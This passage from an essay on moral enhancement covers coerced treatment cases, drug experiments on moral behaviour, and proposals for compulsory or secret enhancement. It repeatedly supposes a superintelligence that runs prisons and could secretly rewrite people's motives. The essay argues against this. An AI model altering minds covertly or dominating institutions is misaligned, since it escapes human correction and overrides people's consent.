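Danaher's argument about the value of freedom is therefore the stronger of the two. It applies even to Alex, whose treatment plainly makes him less free. The argument that enhancement preserves freedom requires a better method than Brodsky's, and it doesn't remove the worry about control. But even if a world with fewer murders is better, it doesn't follow that anyone may strap Alex into the chair. Brodsky's defence is that Alex agreed to the treatment.

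### Apomorphine in Iowa

While Kubrick was filming, staff at the Iowa Security Medical Facility were using something similar to Ludovico's Technique. The state institution held prisoners and other detained people with mental illnesses. Two of them, Gary Knecht and Ronald Stevenson, complained that staff had injected them with apomorphine, a drug that causes vomiting, without their consent. The appeals court's judgment, *Knecht v. Gillman* (Eighth Circuit, 1973), describes how the treatment worked.

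The staff gave each inmate rules of behaviour. He could receive an injection for failing to get up, giving away cigarettes against orders, talking, swearing or lying. If other inmates reported him, a nurse would inject him in a room containing only a toilet, although neither she nor a doctor had seen what he did and no doctor had specifically authorised the injection. Staff made him exercise, and within about fifteen minutes he began to vomit, which lasted from fifteen minutes to an hour. The treatment was meant to make him associate breaking the rules with being sick.

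A doctor at the institution said that the drug changed behaviour in 50 to 60 per cent of cases. An expert from the University of Iowa said that the claimed success rate of such methods was 20 to 50 per cent. The expert called this one worse than a controlled beating, because nobody can control the drug once it is in the body. Neither estimate is much of a guide to moral improvement, because an inmate who stops swearing because he fears the needle has only learned to obey the staff.

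The state called the injections treatment, and the lower court had dismissed the complaint. The appeals court held that calling them treatment did not exempt them from the US constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Making someone vomit for a minor breach of the rules violated that ban, the court ruled, unless he had knowingly and intelligently consented.

The judges allowed the drug only with written consent that described the treatment, its purpose and its risks, and a doctor's certificate that the inmate understood it and was competent to agree. A doctor had to authorise every injection, based on what a member of the professional staff had personally seen. An inmate could withdraw his consent at any time, which had not been possible before the ruling. If he said aloud that he wanted to withdraw, the staff had to give him a form at once.

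This last requirement is the opposite of what Ulysses told his crew. An inmate has an obvious reason to withdraw consent when the staff have just caught him lying and he sees the nurse coming. The court let him stop anyway, though a defender of the treatment could say that his earlier, calmer decision should count for more. By the same rule, the manager who authorised the superintelligence in January to block her crimes could cancel that authorisation on Thursday morning, with the pen in her hand.

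The rule makes sense in Iowa, where the staff would otherwise decide which of an inmate's wishes were real, and where the harm from stopping treatment was some extra swearing. It is harder to defend when six hundred people would lose their pensions if treatment stopped.

### John Doe's agreement to brain surgery

In the same year, a Michigan court considered the case of a man it called John Doe, who had agreed to something far more drastic. He had been charged with murdering and raping a student nurse in or before 1955, while he was a patient in a state hospital. A court had committed him without trial to another hospital as a "criminal sexual psychopath". He had been there for more than seventeen years when two doctors, Ernst Rodin and Jacques Gottlieb, chose him for an experiment.

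The doctors wanted to compare surgery on the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, with a drug that suppresses male hormones, to see whether either would control aggression. They planned for 24 patients but found only one, Doe, who was suitable for the surgery. He signed a form agreeing that the doctors could put wires into his brain, look for an abnormality and destroy any tissue that seemed responsible. The form warned that testing the wires might make him want to attack someone, and that he could die. One committee approved the science and another approved his consent.

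A lawyer named Gabe Kaimowitz heard about the plan, told a newspaper and went to court. The publicity led the state to cancel the funding. In March 1973 the judges ruled that Doe's detention was unconstitutional, and they later released him. They still ruled on consent to the surgery, because someone could have restarted the experiment. In *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health* (Wayne County Circuit Court, 1973), they held that a patient detained against his will could not validly consent to experimental brain surgery meant to change his behaviour.

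The judges said that consent must be competent, knowing and voluntary. Doe was intelligent enough to understand the consent form, but hospital staff had made nearly every decision for him for seventeen years, and he testified that it was extraordinary for a doctor to ask what he preferred. The judges thought that living this way weakens a person's ability to decide and his sense that his own mind and body are worth protecting.

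He also couldn't know what he was agreeing to, because nobody knew what the operation would do. Witnesses said such surgery could flatten the emotions, damage memory and reduce the ability to learn, and sometimes made patients angrier. Even Vernon Mark, a prominent defender of brain surgery for violent epileptics, had told Rodin that he had no ethical right to operate on patients without epilepsy.

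The judges doubted that Doe's consent was voluntary, even though no one had threatened him, because the hospital controlled whether he could have a lamp in his room, go on a picnic with his family, or ever leave. He agreed partly to show the doctors that he was cooperative. The judges called this setting "inherently coercive", meaning that it put pressure on patients even when nobody was trying to.

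Doe's later change of mind supports them. In January, while waiting for the surgery, he had said that he would want it even if he were not confined, provided tests showed that it would help. Once he was free and the hospital no longer had power over him, he withdrew his consent. His release may not have been the only reason, because by then he had also sat through a trial about the dangers of the operation.

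The hospital's side argued that if thirteen other patients could write a letter refusing the surgery, others could freely agree to it. The judges called the letter irrelevant, which seems too quick, since it shows that at least some detained patients could resist the pressure. But it doesn't show that those who agreed did so freely. A patient who refuses is going against the pressure, so his answer probably reflects what he wants, while one who agrees may just be giving in.

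The judges also said that the same detained patients could consent to accepted brain operations, and perhaps to this one if it stopped being experimental. But if dependence on the hospital made free consent impossible, it would do so for those operations too. The judges answered that consent must meet a higher standard when a procedure is dangerous, irreversible and unlikely to help. On that reading, the pressure on Doe was only part of the reason his signature didn't count.

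They added that government has no right to control people's minds, and that the constitutional right to free speech must also protect the ability to form ideas. In *Aden v. Younger*, a California appeal court called the decision "instructive and persuasive".

### Agreeing with whoever holds the keys

Suppose the manager did sign the transfer, and is now serving eight years. A superintelligence runs the prison and advises the parole board. It tells her truthfully that it can make her honest by Friday, without pain or side effects, and that she can then go home. If she refuses, she will serve the rest of her sentence.

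Two of the objections to Doe's surgery don't apply here, because the treatment is no longer experimental and she can know what it does. The remaining objection is that the party asking for her consent also decides when she is released.

Her defenders might say that the offer can only help her. She was going to prison anyway, and a court that blocked the offer would be taking away a choice in the name of protecting her. This argument is serious, and it also applies to Doe, who had been locked up for seventeen years with no release date. But it depends on her sentence being the same without the offer. If the superintelligence also influences sentences and prison conditions, it can make the alternative so unpleasant that almost anyone would eventually agree.

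A signature obtained this way is weak evidence of what people want. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all prisoners would choose the treatment even if they could refuse without penalty. Suppose also that 95 per cent of those prisoners sign, but so do 80 per cent of the others, because they want to go home.

| The prisoner's answer | Chance that she would want the treatment if refusing cost nothing |
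|---|---|
| Nobody has asked her yet | 50% |
| She signs | about 54% |
| She refuses | 20% |

Her signature tells the prison almost nothing, though a refusal tells it a good deal.

The obvious remedy is to separate the two powers. The Harvard law professor Paul Freund, whom the Michigan judges quote, suggested that prison experiments should carry no promise of parole, and that prisons should not routinely refuse parole to prisoners who decline to take part. People who did not care about the manager's answer would then set her sentence, and it would be the same whatever she answered.

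That remedy works less well as the other party becomes more powerful. A hospital controls its patients, but a judge can overrule the hospital, as happened in Michigan. If one superintelligence ran the prison, the courts and most of the economy, nobody could overrule it, and it would not need to promise anything. People would try to guess what it wanted. The official in charge of Michigan's mental hospitals testified that detained patients tend to tell their doctors what they think the doctors want to hear, and people would presumably do the same with a machine that decided their prospects.

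To make her consent meaningful, someone could start with an easily reversible change, restore her original state after a month, and ask her again once she was free. Doe was, in effect, asked again once free.

None of this shows that consent is always necessary. Both cases involved people who were already locked up, so the public was protected with or without treatment. The treatments were also unreliable. Every witness in the Michigan case agreed that the surgery gave no assurance that a dangerous man could safely go home. Neither court had to decide whether to allow altering a person's mind without consent when nothing else could save a victim.

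### Lewis on curing wrongdoers

If consent to treatment in prison is so doubtful, a government might stop asking for it and treat crime as an illness. C. S. Lewis attacked this idea in his 1949 essay *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment*. He wrote that many of his contemporaries thought it barbarous to punish people because they deserved it, and accepted only deterring others or mending the criminal as good reasons for a sentence. They considered this view merciful, but Lewis believed it took away a criminal's rights.

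He argues that only desert connects punishment with justice. If we treat a sentence as a cure, we ask only whether it works, not whether it is just. Someone who deserves two years for theft has a right to leave when they are over, whereas a patient stays until the experts say he is better or he learns to fool them. Ordinary people can also object that a sentence is too harsh, as English juries did in the eighteenth century when they refused to convict, but they have no standing to dispute a diagnosis.

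Lewis feared kind rulers as much as wicked ones. A robber baron may get tired or have enough money, but people who torment us for our own good "do so with the approval of their own conscience", and so have no reason to stop. A wicked government could also use the theory to call any opinion a disease, and Lewis expected that Christianity might one day be treated as one.

Something like this happened in Britain in 1952, three years after Lewis's essay. A court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing of gross indecency for having sex with a man. Like Alex, he consented to treatment because the alternative was prison. Doctors gave him hormone injections to suppress his sexual desires, trying to cure something that was not wrong.

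A superintelligence would remove some of what Lewis disliked, because it could cure people in a moment and nobody would spend years waiting for experts to release them. But nobody could fool it, and it would be even harder to limit treatment. If the aim is to cure people, there is no reason to wait until they commit a crime, or to treat only the fault that led to it. The superintelligence might be able to cure the manager's greed as easily when she was twenty as on the day of the fraud, and it might be able to cure her rudeness too.

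The usual reply is that prison also changes minds without consent. It separates people from their families, frightens them, and puts them among other criminals for years. The Michigan judges relied on this effect when they found that confinement had damaged Doe's ability to decide. If the state may do that to someone who has committed a serious crime, it is odd to say it may never alter his mind. A prisoner might reasonably think a safe injection would leave more of him intact than ten years in a cell.

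This reply defeats any claim that the state must never alter a criminal's mind, but it doesn't make prison and treatment equal. Prison usually changes people as a side effect and leaves them able to think that the judge was wrong, while a treatment that changes a person's values may remove that thought as well. The public can also argue about the length of a prison sentence. Lewis wrote that only "enormous ill-desert" could justify compulsory cure, so a defender of the God Machine could accept his demand for desert and still treat people convicted of murder. But the machine acts before the murder, when the person it alters doesn't yet deserve any punishment for it.

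### A right to mental integrity

The law that protected Doe was mostly about bodies. A surgeon who cuts someone without permission commits battery. The law is much less clear about what offence a person commits if he changes someone's mind for the worse without touching her. *Crimes Against Minds*, a 2014 paper by the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, points out this gap. It proposes a human right to mental self-determination and a new crime of severely interfering with another person's mind. Bublitz and Merkel are more suspicious of interventions that bypass a person's control over her own thinking than of ones she can notice and answer. On their approach, editing the manager's memory would need far more justification than arguing with her.

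Chile has gone furthest towards writing such a right into law. In 2021 it amended its constitution to say that science and technology must respect people's physical and mental integrity, and that the law must especially protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a senator who had campaigned for the change, later bought a headset that records electrical activity in the brain, made by the American company Emotiv. He complained that Emotiv was keeping his recordings, and the company replied that he had accepted its terms. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data, and held that agreeing to one use of such information does not amount to agreeing to its use in research.

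This case was fairly mild, since it concerned reading Girardi's brain and nobody had altered his mind. But the judges, like the appeals court in the Iowa case fifty years earlier, would not treat a general agreement given at the start as permission for whatever came later.

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology that calls for free and informed consent. UNESCO also warned employers against using the technology to monitor workers' productivity, and said that any use at work needs explicit consent. An employee whose manager asks to record her brain activity is in a much milder version of Doe's position because she can quit, but she may still wonder how refusing would affect her career.

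None of these texts settles how much a right to mental integrity should weigh against a life. If the right is absolute, a superintelligence may not alter a man's mind even when nothing else will stop him from killing his child. If the right allows exceptions, preventing that killing is the most obvious candidate, and somebody has to decide which others to allow.

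## Drugs that shift moral behaviour, and the proposal to give them in secret

The inmates in Iowa obeyed because they dreaded the next injection, but some ordinary medicines may change moral choices without making anyone afraid. Researchers have given healthy volunteers the antidepressant citalopram, the heart drug propranolol and a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin to see whether the volunteers would treat other people differently. Some philosophers think that if such treatments worked well enough, governments should make everyone take them, and one has argued that it would be better not to tell people.

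### Citalopram and the price of a shock

*Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (Crockett, Clark and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment with citalopram, a drug that prolongs the action of serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors, there were 24 volunteers, and each took citalopram, a placebo and a drug that acts on a different brain chemical, without knowing which was which. They judged moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a large man off a footbridge into the path of a runaway trolley if that is the only way to stop it from killing five workers. On citalopram they were less willing to approve of harming one person to save several, but only when the harm was vivid and personal, as it is on the footbridge.

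Siegel and Crockett (2013), in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, add that volunteers who scored high on a test of empathy accounted for almost all of this effect. If that holds generally, citalopram would do least for people with low empathy, the ones a government would most want to treat.

Judgements about imaginary trolleys may not predict what people do. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, therefore used real money and real electric shocks. They gave 89 volunteers either citalopram or a placebo. Each volunteer then made 172 choices between extra money and fewer painful shocks, knowing that a computer would pick one choice and carry it out. Sometimes the volunteer would receive the shocks, and sometimes a stranger would. The choices revealed how much money each shock was worth to them:

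| Who receives the shock | Price per shock on placebo | Price per shock on citalopram |
|---|---|---|
| The volunteer | 35p | 60p |
| A stranger | 44p | 73p |

Over the whole experiment, volunteers on citalopram chose about 35 fewer shocks for the stranger. But the drug raised the price they put on their own pain and on the stranger's by a similar degree, so it seems to have made them more averse to pain in general and no more inclined to put others first. A parallel experiment with 86 volunteers tested levodopa, a treatment for Parkinson's disease. People on a placebo took more care to avoid a stranger's pain than their own. Levodopa reduced that difference, and the people who took it chose about ten more shocks for the stranger.

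It is debatable whether citalopram improved anyone. *Normal Human Variation* reports that Harris has repeatedly used the trolley result to argue against moral enhancement by drugs, partly in papers written with the bioethicist Sarah Chan. If pushing the man is right, citalopram made the volunteers' judgement worse.

The same problem comes up in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything, so refusing an unfair offer means giving up money to punish greed. Siegel and Crockett report that people refused fewer unfair offers on citalopram. An office full of people on the drug might be more peaceful, but a deputy might also be readier to overlook a manager's theft from the pension fund.

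These results come from single doses. *Adaptive Hot Cognition*, a journal editorial, describes an experiment in which volunteers took supplements of tryptophan, which the body uses to make serotonin, over a longer period. They refused very unfair offers *more* often. A long boost to serotonin may therefore have the opposite effect to a short one, and improving a whole population would require a long one.

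### Propranolol and racial bias

The implicit association test measures how quickly people sort words and faces. They first use one key for white faces and pleasant words and another for black faces and unpleasant words, then repeat the task with the pairings swapped. People who are slower with the second arrangement get a higher score for implicit bias.

In *Propranolol reduces implicit negative racial bias* (2012), Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues gave the test to 36 white volunteers, half of whom had taken a single dose of propranolol and half a placebo. The average score was 0.26 with the drug and 1.02 with the placebo, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call large. About a third of those on propranolol, and nobody on the placebo, were quicker with the second arrangement. The drug made no difference to how warmly volunteers said they felt towards black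 people.

Savulescu, one of the researchers, worked with much of the same team on a second experiment with 40 volunteers. In *β-Adrenoceptor blockade modulates fusiform gyrus activity to black versus white faces*, Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues (2015) again found a lower score with propranolol, 0.46 against 0.81. This time the result was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. On the usual two-tailed test, the p-value would be about 0.08, above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

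Chris Chambers, a psychologist at Cardiff University, told the Science Media Centre after the first experiment that propranolol might have altered unconscious processing in general, or that the slower heartbeat might explain the result. Neither experiment tested whether anyone treated a black person better, so a faster response on a sorting task may not mean that a judge who took propranolol would pass fairer sentences.

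### Oxytocin, trust and one's own group

In the trust game, an investor decides how much money to hand to a stranger. The experimenters triple that amount, and the stranger decides how much to give back. *Oxytocin increases trust in humans* (Kosfeld, 2005) compared 29 investors who had sniffed oxytocin with 29 who had sniffed a placebo. Thirteen investors in the oxytocin group handed over the maximum, compared with six in the placebo group.

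The finding became famous, but six studies had failed to replicate it by 2015, according to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, a 2022 review of the field. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) reports two failed attempts to reproduce a different result, in which people on oxytocin had been more willing to leave an envelope of confidential information open. The senior researcher behind the 2005 study then joined Carolyn Declerck and others in a much larger test, and they registered their analysis in advance. In 2020 they concluded that the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed".

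Oxytocin may still increase trust in people who trust others little. Declerck's team had seen signs of this, and in 2026 a group that again included Declerck tested it in 359 such men, with preregistered predictions. In *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*, Vogt, Bengart and colleagues report that the drug raised trust by roughly 15 per cent. The University of Zurich, where one of the researchers works, calls this robust evidence. It is much better evidence than the original 58 investors provided, but it concerns distrustful men playing an anonymous game for money.

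Even a reliable increase in trust could do harm, since an investor who trusts a cheat loses his money. Oxytocin may also make people favour their own group. Terbeck and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which Carsten De Dreu and others gave oxytocin to Dutch volunteers and tested their associations with Dutch people and with Arabs or Germans. The hormone strengthened the volunteers' favouritism towards the Dutch.

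### Brain stimulation and aggression

Researchers can also alter brain activity from outside the skull, with weak electric currents or magnetic pulses. Darby and Pascual-Leone (2017), in *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, reviewed 48 papers on how this affects moral behaviour. The results for aggression point in several directions:

- In one experiment, a current over the right side of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, reduced unprovoked aggression by 1.5 standard deviations, but only in men.
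- A current over a nearby area reduced aggression by 0.62 standard deviations in people whom others had just excluded from a group.
- A current meant to excite the left side and quieten the right increased aggression.
- Another experiment, which tried both sides, found no effect.

Darby and Pascual-Leone warn that the literature probably leaves out many failures because journals prefer positive results. They also point out that nobody can be sure what a given current does to the brain beneath it.

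The most instructive experiment in their review used two games. In the ultimatum game, where the other player could refuse a low offer, stimulating the right prefrontal cortex increased giving by about a third. In the dictator game, where the other player had to accept any offer, the same stimulation reduced giving. Darby and Pascual-Leone suggest that it made people attend more to social expectations rather than making them more altruistic. A researcher who had run only the ultimatum game could easily have concluded that the stimulation made people less selfish.

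### Would a superintelligence do better?

Existing treatments are imprecise. Citalopram affects serotonin throughout the brain, and the current used in electrical brain stimulation spreads beyond its target. A superintelligence could presumably act on one circuit in one person, check the result and adjust the dose. It might even find a treatment that works on people with little empathy.

But greater precision would not help when the same motive is good in one situation and bad in another. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* gives the example of sympathy for victims, which makes someone a better donor to charity but may make her a worse judge in a criminal trial. An impulse to violence is usually dangerous, but it may be useful to a passer-by who sees someone being attacked. The same woman may judge a trial in the morning and come across an assault that evening, so no fixed level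 of sympathy or aggression would suit her in both situations.

The superintelligence could adjust her from hour to hour, but it would be running her life much as the God Machine runs a murderer's. Or it could improve her ability to recognise which situation she is in and what it calls for. That would avoid the problem, since good judgement is useful everywhere, but education also tries to provide that judgement.

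Precision would not settle the footbridge case either. People who understand the case still disagree about whether to push the man, so a superintelligence would have to take a side before it could say which setting was the improvement.

### Does the route matter in itself?

Harris would object to these treatments even if they worked well, because he thinks that they bypass reasoning and that prejudice is a failure of reasoning. In his view, an aversion to some racial group rests on false beliefs, unlike a brute reaction such as a fear of spiders, so the obvious remedies are education and argument.

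Douglas answers that racial bias can also exist without racist beliefs. He cites research in which people's implicit bias did not correlate with how far they accepted racial stereotypes. The propranolol experiments fit this, since the drug lowered the bias score without changing what volunteers said they felt. He adds that a treatment can relieve a feeling without correcting its cause. Painkillers relieve pain this way, and gradual exposure to spiders can cure the fear of someone who still wrongly believes that they are poisonous.

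His main example is a judge called James, who grew up among racists. James rejects their views but knows that his old reactions still push him towards harsher sentences for African-American defendants, so he takes a drug to weaken them. Those reactions were interfering with his reasoning, so he can now weigh the evidence more freely, even though the drug gives him no new reasons. This seems a good answer to Harris, at least for someone who knows what is wrong with him and asks for help.

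In his 2007 book *Neuroethics*, the philosopher Neil Levy defends a more general principle of parity, which holds that changing someone's brain is no worse in itself than changing her surroundings. Anyone who objects to a drug therefore has to name a specific fault, such as being dangerous, hidden or hard to reverse, and object equally to a school or an advertisement with the same fault.

Focquaert and Schermer are concerned with how much the person does herself, but they accept that the direct route isn't wrong in itself and would allow it with safeguards. Their view is closer to Levy's than it first appears, because he could count the loss of an active part as one way in which other things are not equal.

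James can satisfy all of them except perhaps Harris. He chose the drug, he knows what it is for, and he can stop taking it if his colleagues say it has made him careless. If a court official secretly stirred it into his coffee instead, it might improve his sentencing just as much, but James would have no part in the change and no reason to watch for side effects.

### The argument from ultimate harm

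Persson and Savulescu's 2008 paper went much further. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu, 2011) restates its argument in reply to Harris. For most of history people lived in small groups with simple tools, and human moral feelings are suited to that life. Even the sense of justice works mainly within the group. Technology has changed far more than these feelings have. By the middle of the twentieth century, a few states could destroy the world with nuclear weapons. Persson and Savulescu expect that in this century perhaps millions of people will be able to do so, using engineered diseases or other new technologies.

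They also argue that it is easier to do great harm than great good. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save that many. The campaign to eradicate smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, whereas someone who released a modified virus at the major airports could start a global epidemic much faster. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if anyone removes one card.

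Harris replied that a good person could save the world as quickly as a bad one could destroy it, by killing the bad person before he pressed the button. Persson and Savulescu answered that this saves the world only until somebody else tries, whereas ultimate harm is permanent.

In a large enough population, some people will want to use such weapons. Persson and Savulescu doubt that education can change this in time, because it has produced so little moral progress since Confucius and Socrates compared with the progress of technology. They would also use biology to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They suggest, for example, making men in general more like the men who resemble women in having more empathy and less aggression. In 2008 they said that if such treatments became safe and effective, there would be strong reasons to make them compulsory, like education or fluoride in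 the water, because the people who most needed them would be least inclined to take them.

Some invented numbers show why they thought persuasion wouldn't be enough. Suppose that a million people are each able to cause a catastrophe, and that each has a 1 in 100 million chance of doing so in any year. Together they create a risk of about 1 per cent a year. The chance of getting safely through a century is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 37 per cent, which leaves a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a perfect treatment removed the risk from everyone who took it, the results would be as follows:

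| Who takes the treatment | Risk per year | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1% | 63% |
| Half of the million, at random | 0.5% | 39% |
| 99% of the million, at random | 0.01% | 1% |

Treating half of the million people still leaves a terrible risk, and volunteers would not be a random half. Douglas mentions a survey in which people were less willing to enhance empathy and kindness than any of the other traits on a list of nineteen. Those who did volunteer would mostly be people who already cared about not hurting anyone. Suppose that all the danger comes from a thousand of the million, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance a year, so that the total risk is the same as before. If everyone else volunteers, 99.9 per cent of people are treated and the risk over a century is still 63 per cent.

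This is a strong argument against relying on volunteers, but it also weakens the case for treating everyone. Altering only the dangerous thousand would remove the whole risk, so altering the other 999,000 would achieve nothing. Compelling everyone makes sense only if nobody can identify the thousand, and a superintelligence that understood people well enough to improve them could probably do so.

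The treatment would also have to work much better than anything in the experiments. If it halved each person's risk, giving it to the whole million would leave a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe. If it worked like citalopram in the 2010 study, and the thousand had little empathy, it might change almost nothing. Harris pointed out that stupidity and incompetence are dangerous too, and Persson and Savulescu agree. If laboratory accidents added a risk of 0.2 per cent a year, making everyone perfectly good would still leave about an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe in a century.

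Harris's objection that better motives cannot ensure safety applies here too. Persson and Savulescu partly concede it when they answer the charge that their proposal restricts freedom. They say that if free choices are not fully determined, no treatment can be fully effective. In that case, some of the million could still choose to destroy the world.

### Putting it in the water

In a 2019 paper in the journal *Bioethics*, the philosopher Parker Crutchfield argued that *if* moral enhancement should be compulsory, it should also be secret. His argument runs roughly like this:

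1. Compulsory enhancement would protect the whole population from a grave danger, as vaccination and quarantine do.
2. So the ethics of public health should govern it.
3. Public health ethics favours the programme that better serves utility, liberty, equality and autonomy.
4. A secret programme would serve these values better than an open one.
5. So the programme should be secret.

There are plausible reasons for step 4. An open programme would have to track down everyone who refused and treat them by force. The most dangerous people would have the strongest reason to hide, and some might do harm before they were treated. In a secret programme, nobody could refuse, so nobody would be punished for refusing. Everybody would be treated alike, and people could get on with their lives without feeling coerced. In 2020, when many Americans were refusing to wear masks, Crutchfield suggested in *The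 Conversation* that moral enhancement might help people cooperate against the pandemic, and mentioned the water supply as a way to deliver it.

The public health comparison doesn't support secrecy, which is where he needs it most. Towns that put fluoride in their water generally do so openly. Residents can vote against it or buy bottled water, and dentists can compare the teeth of children in different towns. Quarantine restricts people far more severely, but they know they are in it and can ask a court to let them out. Someone who is drugged in secret can do none of this. She may not feel coerced, but people can lose freedom without noticing, like the traveller in Harris's example who doesn't feel confined when the authorities secretly cancel his passport.

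Giving drugs in secret also rules out medical screening. Before giving anyone propranolol, Terbeck and colleagues examined the volunteers and excluded people with asthma or heart disease, for whom the drug can be dangerous. If a woman was given it secretly and her asthma suddenly got worse, she couldn't tell her doctor what she had taken, and the doctor might prescribe something that harmed her further.

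Secrecy would also make it very hard to discover that the treatment didn't work. Suppose a government had read Kosfeld's paper in 2005 and secretly begun to give the whole country oxytocin. Scientists unaware of this could still have run trials, but their placebo groups would have been taking oxytocin too, so the trials might have found no difference between the groups whether or not the hormone worked. In fact, it took fifteen years of open disagreement to overturn the simple version of the paper's claim. Meanwhile, the government would have been giving the country a hormone that may increase favouritism towards one's own group.

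Crutchfield could answer that the programme's own scientists would leave some towns untreated and compare them with the treated ones. That would help, but the scientists would be checking their own work, and they would have to lie to everyone who asked why the towns differed. If the secret came out, people might well stop trusting tap water and vaccines, and more of them would die of ordinary diseases.

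### Rakić's case for volunteers

The philosopher Vojin Rakić argued in 2014 that moral enhancement should remain voluntary. He accepts that people often fail to do what they believe is right, and that biological treatment might help them. But he thinks Persson and Savulescu's proposal for compulsory enhancement shows a bias towards survival, because it would sacrifice a freedom that is part of being human. A state could still encourage people to take the treatment.

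The thousand dangerous people are a problem for this view, because a tax rebate is unlikely to persuade someone who wants to end the world. Rakić's principle might work better if governments applied it to people who work with the weapons. The US armed forces already require people who work with nuclear weapons to pass reliability checks. A laboratory that handles lethal viruses could similarly employ only people who had agreed to a safe, proven treatment. This would put some pressure on biologists, but one who declined could study something else, whereas John Doe had no such alternative in his Michigan hospital. The rule would alter only people who chose to work with these viruses, and it would cover many of those who could cause a catastrophe, though not someone who grew a virus in a garage.

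### Who would run the programme?

Sparrow's doubt about the people who would build the God Machine applies here too, because the first people to run the programme would have the same faults as everyone else. If they took the treatment first, no untreated person in charge could judge whether it had improved them. If they didn't take it, people with those faults would control everyone else's motives.

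Douglas takes this danger seriously, although he defends voluntary treatment. He gives the example of Heinrich Himmler, who helped to organise the murder of Europe's Jews and believed that morality required it. Himmler would have seen suppressing sympathy for Jews as a moral improvement. Douglas also describes the work of José Delgado, a Yale physiologist who stopped a charging bull by stimulating its brain and sent a woman into a rage while she was calmly playing the guitar. In 1969 Delgado said he hoped such methods would produce a "less cruel, happier, and better man". Within months, other scientists were recommending brain stimulation to put down civil rights riots, and researchers later used it to try to "cure" homosexuality.

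Douglas replies that history also contains better examples, such as parents who reward small children for sharing. He thinks it would take a detailed historical study to show that attempts to improve people's emotions usually make them worse. That seems a fair defence of James and his tablet. It is less reassuring about a secret national programme, because a parent's mistake harms a few children and other people can see it.

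The administrators could also exploit the people they had improved. Specker and colleagues report that one argument in the literature is the fear that enhancement would leave the virtuous at the mercy of the vicious. The people running a secret programme would know which water was drugged and could avoid it. They would remain as suspicious and ruthless as ever while the public grew more trusting, which would make it easier for a dishonest official to take advantage of them.

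A superintelligence might be free of greed and racial prejudice, and it could run the trials more carefully than any ministry. But someone would have to tell it what counts as better behaviour, and if it worked in secret, nobody outside could find out that the instruction was wrong.

### Guarding the weapons instead

Persson and Savulescu assume people cannot defend themselves well enough against the worst weapons. They mention an Ebola vaccine that worked in monkeys only if researchers gave it within thirty minutes of exposure. They also say the former Soviet Union might have enough stray plutonium for 20,000 bombs, which would be very hard to detect inside lead cases. In 2011 these were good reasons to worry about motives as well as weapons.

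A superintelligence able to rewire motives safely would presumably be good at other kinds of science too. It could track plutonium, refuse to make the DNA of lethal viruses for people with no good reason to order it, and develop vaccines much faster. If it stopped 99 per cent of attempted catastrophes, whoever attempted them, the risk over a century would fall from 63 per cent to 1 per cent on the earlier figures, the same as if it had altered 99 per cent of the million at random. The dangerous thousand couldn't avoid these safeguards by declining to volunteer. Good safeguards would also stop some accidents that better motives might not prevent.

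A superintelligence acting as a guard would make mistakes as well. It might refuse a virus sample to a researcher who needed it for a vaccine, and people could die because of the delay. But she would know it had refused her and could appeal. If it instead took away her wish to work on viruses, she would find another career and never complain.

The case for altering people is strongest when a weapon needs no special materials that could be guarded. If anybody could make a lethal virus from kitchen supplies, the superintelligence would have to watch every kitchen or change whoever might try it. Constant surveillance would be miserable, and some people might prefer a small change to their motives. They could still volunteer for it. Those who refused could be watched instead, which would at least leave them able to object to the surveillance. But watching them would fail if they acted faster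 than anyone could reach them, and then the argument from victims would apply again, with billions of victims.

Persson and Savulescu count artificial intelligence among the technologies that could destroy life on Earth. A system that could secretly change what everyone wants would surely be one of them, since it could make people indifferent to their own survival as easily as it could make them kind. Somebody would have to guard it before anyone used it to make the million safe.

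## Character and memory rewritten overnight

The drugs in these experiments shift a few choices and then wear off. The philosopher Alfred Mele has spent three decades studying imaginary people who go to bed with one set of values and wake up with another.

In a thought experiment from Alfred Mele's 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth has thought hard about how she wants to live, and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to work like Ann but has failed to persuade her. He secretly hires psychologists to find out which values drive Ann, and brainwashers to install them in Beth and remove any values that compete with them. Beth wakes up eager to get to the office. When she reflects on her new life, she approves of it as wholeheartedly as Ann does of hers. Mele concludes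 that Ann governs her own life and Beth doesn't, although their values now match.

Mele's 2019 book *Manipulated Agents* is about praise and blame. Chuck is a murderer who trained himself when young to enjoy cruelty without reservation, and Sally is one of the kindest people alive. In "One Bad Day", manipulators give Sally values like Chuck's overnight and she kills someone. In "One Good Day", Chuck wakes up with values like Sally's and does something good. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mele holds that the manipulated person isn't morally responsible, even though someone else with roughly the same state of mind would be. He gave a gentler example in an interview with the Social Trends Institute. Two fathers take out huge loans to send their daughters to university. George has been a devoted parent for years, while Manny cared little about his daughter until aliens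 replaced his values the night before. Mele gives George credit for the loan and Manny none.

### Does the new person deserve credit?

Suppose the superintelligence does this to the manager on Wednesday night, giving her the values of her honest deputy. On Thursday she tears up the transfer and tells the trustees what she had planned, knowing she will lose her job for it.

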